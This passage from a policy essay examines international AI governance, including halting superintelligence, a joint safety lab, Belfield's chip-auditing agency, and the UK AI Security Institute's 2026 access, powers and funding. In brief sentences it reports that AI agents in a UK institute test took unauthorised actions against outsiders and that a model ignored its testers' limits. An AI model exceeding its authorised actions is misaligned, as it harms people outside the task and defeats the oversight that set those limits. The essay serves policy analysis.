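Some advocates want states to use such powers to stop development altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that states hold off from building AI far more capable than people. It acknowledges that the world would forgo some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections could leak sensitive information. The agreement would also create some risk of authoritarian abuse, though its supporters think the present course carries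 a greater one.

People who hold this view also reject the joint lab. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody knows how to build superhuman AI safely, so bringing everyone together would not help. It says a group of alchemists cannot turn lead into gold any better than one alchemist can. It also argues that the lab's leaders would have to refuse tempting research proposals for decades, and compares them to the managers who, after several delays, launched the space shuttle *Challenger* because launching shuttles was their job.

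Brundage could answer the alchemy argument by saying that his lab would do safety research before it built anything superhuman. That answer is persuasive only if the problem can be solved in the time available and the lab would stop if it could not. The point about institutional pressure is harder to answer, though the site describes it as less certain. The same pressure could affect an inspectorate that licenses training runs, especially if its mandate includes promoting AI.

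### How the three could work together

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) combines a joint lab and an inspectorate in a proposal for four institutions. Each country would regulate large training runs at home. An International AI Agency would set common standards and check compliance. An agreement on chips would give states a reason to take part. The United States and its allies would build frontier AI together with companies.

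The agency would grow out of the network in five stages. Safety institutes would first test a new generation of models and then set up ways to share data and do research together. At AI summits, governments would turn the resulting best practices into agreed safeguards. The agency would then monitor compliance, at first only by checking whether companies had published the safety policies they had promised. Finally, inspectors would try out audits of data centres.

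Some of this monitoring could happen remotely. An auditor would send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing. States without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this could work because many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, fewer than for any of the controlled nuclear goods he compares them with.

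The allied project would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot succeeded, absorb the remaining projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries. It would concentrate frontier training in well-protected facilities. Belfield judged that in 2024 no company had reached even level three of the five security levels, the level that should stop criminal gangs.

Belfield's scheme answers several of the objections to the separate institutions. The network provides evidence about which limits are necessary, the agency has some power to act on it, and the controls on chips keep outsiders from overtaking the allied lab. But the institutes would have to share much more than Thurnherr recommends. Belfield's examples include telling other institutes when a company plans to start a training run. The scheme also assumes frontier AI will continue to need enormous computing power, and Belfield concedes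 that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken it.

China is a further difficulty. Forethought warns that an international project without China could lead to racing or conflict, and Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the allies have merged their projects. By then, Beijing might see the agency as the inspection arm of a rival developer. Bringing China into the agency before the allies start building would reduce that suspicion, but the United States would have to accept inspections of its own companies before it got a joint lab in return.

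## How far the network's access, authority and capacity reach

Belfield would turn the network into an agency with real powers, while the network's defenders think it can do useful work without such powers. Who is right depends on whether the institutes get access to new models in time, whether anyone acts on their findings, whether they have enough money and staff, and whether their governments continue to back them. Events in 2026 provided evidence on each.

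### Access to unreleased models

The UK institute has no legal power to make a company submit a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute's pre-deployment tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but notes that the tests depend on companies' goodwill. Events in autumn 2026 showed that they also depended on the White House.

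On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, at first only to a set of American organisations. According to AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, it is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.1, which went on general sale that day, but keeps its full hacking and biology abilities. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute when releasing a model. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute was still working closely with companies, including Anthropic. *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that Anthropic had not explained the decision by 9 September.

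A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official said that Washington wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". There is some sense in this, because if a model can find flaws in government software, it is safer to fix them before more people can use the model. But the request also kept the model from a close ally with long experience of testing for this danger.

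The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, led the British government's behind-the-scenes lobbying. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, calls this a big win for Britain. Narayan was due to say in a speech the next day that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. The legal changes he planned to announce would require operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches, but would not require developers to submit models for testing.

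Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute regained access after 17 days, but this is the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, about 40 days before the Telegraph's report. The institute missed the pre-deployment testing, for which it would have needed the model even earlier. Butcher says that a White House order in September prompted Anthropic's restriction, but the order probably came before September. The end date is also uncertain, because the Telegraph reported that developers could share their models again, which does not show when the institute received one.

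It is less clear when the institute lost access to OpenAI's models. It tested the company's Astra model in the same week that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without the institute's testing. Both companies released more models on 22 September, and press reports suggested that the institute would not get to test them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that neither company replied to a request for confirmation. In October the Telegraph described the institute's access to unreleased models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as restored, which implies that it had lost access at all three.

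Defenders of voluntary testing can point out that the disruption was short and that Britain ended it without a treaty or a new law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that the institute can do much without early access, such as helping British testing firms meet a recognised standard or studying how to verify what AI agents have done. This work is a good use of the institute's staff, but a government cannot learn from it what the next model can do.

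Parliament could require developers to submit models before selling them in Britain. Such a law would compel a reluctant company but would not override the US government, which Stan notes had earlier blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. An American company cannot obey a British order to hand over a model if American law forbids the transfer. A firm commitment from Washington would therefore help the institute more than a British statute. The test will be whether the institute gets to examine the next few American frontier models before release, including those that worry Washington most.

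### Authority to act on a finding

If the UK institute finds that a new model could help a beginner make a pathogen, it can warn the developer and ministers, but the developer decides what to do. Wählisch argues that this arrangement also discourages frankness, because an institute that criticises a company too harshly may lose access to its next model. The company can mention in its own report that a government tested the model, but leave out what the testers found and whether they considered the company's fixes adequate.

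A private member's bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed in September would go much further. It would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and make the government monitor and restrict possible precursors. But it would not apply to models that American companies train in the United States.

The US government has shown that it can delay a release, but the decisions came from outside CAISI. In June 2026 two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The administration had already placed an export control order on Anthropic, which then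 pulled its Mythos and Fable models, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Anthropic later restored access.

By August the administration was also approving the lists of partners who could use the companies' most capable models early. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports that officials called participation voluntary and that people familiar with the matter disagreed. American companies therefore face something close to a licensing system, but it has no published criteria that a foreign institute could cite to request a delay.

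The EU's AI Office is the main exception among the network's members. The AI Act's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to the model's source code. It can ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

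These powers have two important limits. The Act does not make developers wait for approval before releasing a model, so the AI Office may only be able to act once people are already using it. The rules also apply only to models placed on the European market. A model available only to American organisations, as Mythos 5.1 was at launch, would probably fall outside them, even if someone could steal it or use it to attack European computers. The AI Office can therefore do more than the UK institute about a model sold in Europe, though it might learn less about one that has not been released.

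A defender of the network could argue that one body can test while another enforces. Air accident investigators in many countries cannot ground an airline, but regulators act on their reports, and people may speak more openly to an investigator who cannot punish them. This is a good argument where a regulator is ready to act. Wählisch wants Germany to decide in advance which authority can demand corrections, when the AI Office must become involved, and when the public should hear about a danger. He warns that the new German institute could otherwise produce impressive research that has no effect.

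If the institutes published how many serious flaws they had reported before release, how many the developers had fixed, and how often a developer had gone ahead against their advice, outsiders could judge whether voluntary testing works and how much the institutes' missing powers matter. The UK institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities, which shows that its testers are good at their job, but not what a company does when fixing a flaw would mean losing weeks to a competitor.

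### Money and staff

The members' resources differ so much that it is hard to call any of them typical. The UK institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, about a twelfth as much per year. Australia announced A$29.9 million to set up its own. France formed its institute by coordinating existing bodies, without creating a new legal entity, so its budget is a poor guide to how many people do the work. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them write guidance, support European industry or enforce the law instead of testing models.

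The gap may grow, because the British budget of November 2026 provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Not all of this money should be counted as the institute's budget, but even a tenth of it would exceed what Canada has promised its institute over five years.

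Good funding does not guarantee safe testing. In July 2026, AI agents in a UK institute test took unauthorised actions against people outside the test. The institute disclosed the incident and tightened its security, as it describes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Smaller institutes that want to test the same abilities will need similar protections, which makes it more expensive for them to take part.

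Defenders of the network see the differences between institutes as a reason to cooperate. A small institute need not write its own testing software, because several others, including the American one, already use Britain's Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. It can contribute knowledge of local languages and forms of fraud instead of competing for the same few engineers. The joint tests showed that dividing the work this way can reveal problems an English-speaking team would miss.

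But it also makes the other members dependent on Britain. They can run Inspect on an open-weight model without asking anyone, but having Inspect does not give them access to a closed one. If the UK institute loses access to a new American model, the smaller members have no obvious replacement for its findings. Under a sharing policy like Thurnherr's, most of them would not receive its pre-release results even if the institute kept its access. The other members would be less dependent if more of them ran models themselves in the next joint exercise.

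Some of the network's limits come from the state of the science. On 29 November 2026 the UK institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks from AI. They said that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If the best-funded institute in the network cannot say which safeguards will work on the next generation of models, the other members would not be able to say either if they had the same budget. More people would be working on the problem, but that is also a reason to create a joint lab devoted to safety research.

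### Political support and the changes of name

Three renamings in 2025 raised doubts about whether governments still cared about AI safety. In February, the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The change narrowed the institute's remit, but most of its work on dangerous capabilities already fitted the new name.

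The American change in June went further. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Under its new mission, the renamed CAISI would be the companies' main government contact for testing, examine risks to national security, assess the AI of foreign adversaries, and guard against foreign rules that burdened American technology. Wählisch takes this as a warning that a new government can easily redirect an institute. The duty to resist foreign regulation also makes CAISI an awkward partner for the AI Office, which enforces such regulation.

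In December the network replaced "safety" and "institutes" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". This made it easier for members with different politics to stay, since a government can support measurement without taking a position on how dangerous AI is. The United Kingdom now coordinates the network, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the British institute is well placed to act as an honest broker because neither AI superpower created it. A coordinator can arrange meetings and move shared projects along, but it cannot order another member to share a model. Within a year the United Kingdom was unable to test a leading American model before its release.

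The British institute continued to work on safety in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the new names show governments abandoned it. The institute spent part of the year investigating why a model had ignored the limits its testers set. In their November letter, its directors warned that AI might soon improve itself without human involvement and that its capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The network's members also completed their first joint guidance in July, under the new name.

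The American record is more mixed. When CAISI announced its new testing agreements in May 2026, a spokesperson said the earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing in updated form. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. In October a White House task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). But President Trump argued that American developers should largely police themselves. The United States had also stayed out of the two most recent joint tests.

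The technical work therefore continued, and in the United States it grew. But Washington came to treat the most capable models as a matter of national security, which gives a government equally strong reasons to test them and to keep the models and results to itself. This secrecy hurts the network even when the network benefits from the testing. By autumn 2026 the American government was testing more models than before, but it had also asked companies to make its closest partner wait.

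Britain is now looking for support beyond the network. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during the British presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists its aims as human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on how developers manage those risks, and public benefit. Burnham has offered other countries the UK institute's expertise, and the institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Even a modest G20 agreement would extend to China and India, which are not members of the network.

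Burnham has asked the companies to be transparent and offered to have the institute evaluate their models, so testing remains voluntary. He acknowledged that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027 to act. Before then, the United States could show its support by having CAISI rejoin the joint tests and by saying in writing when its partners may see a new model.
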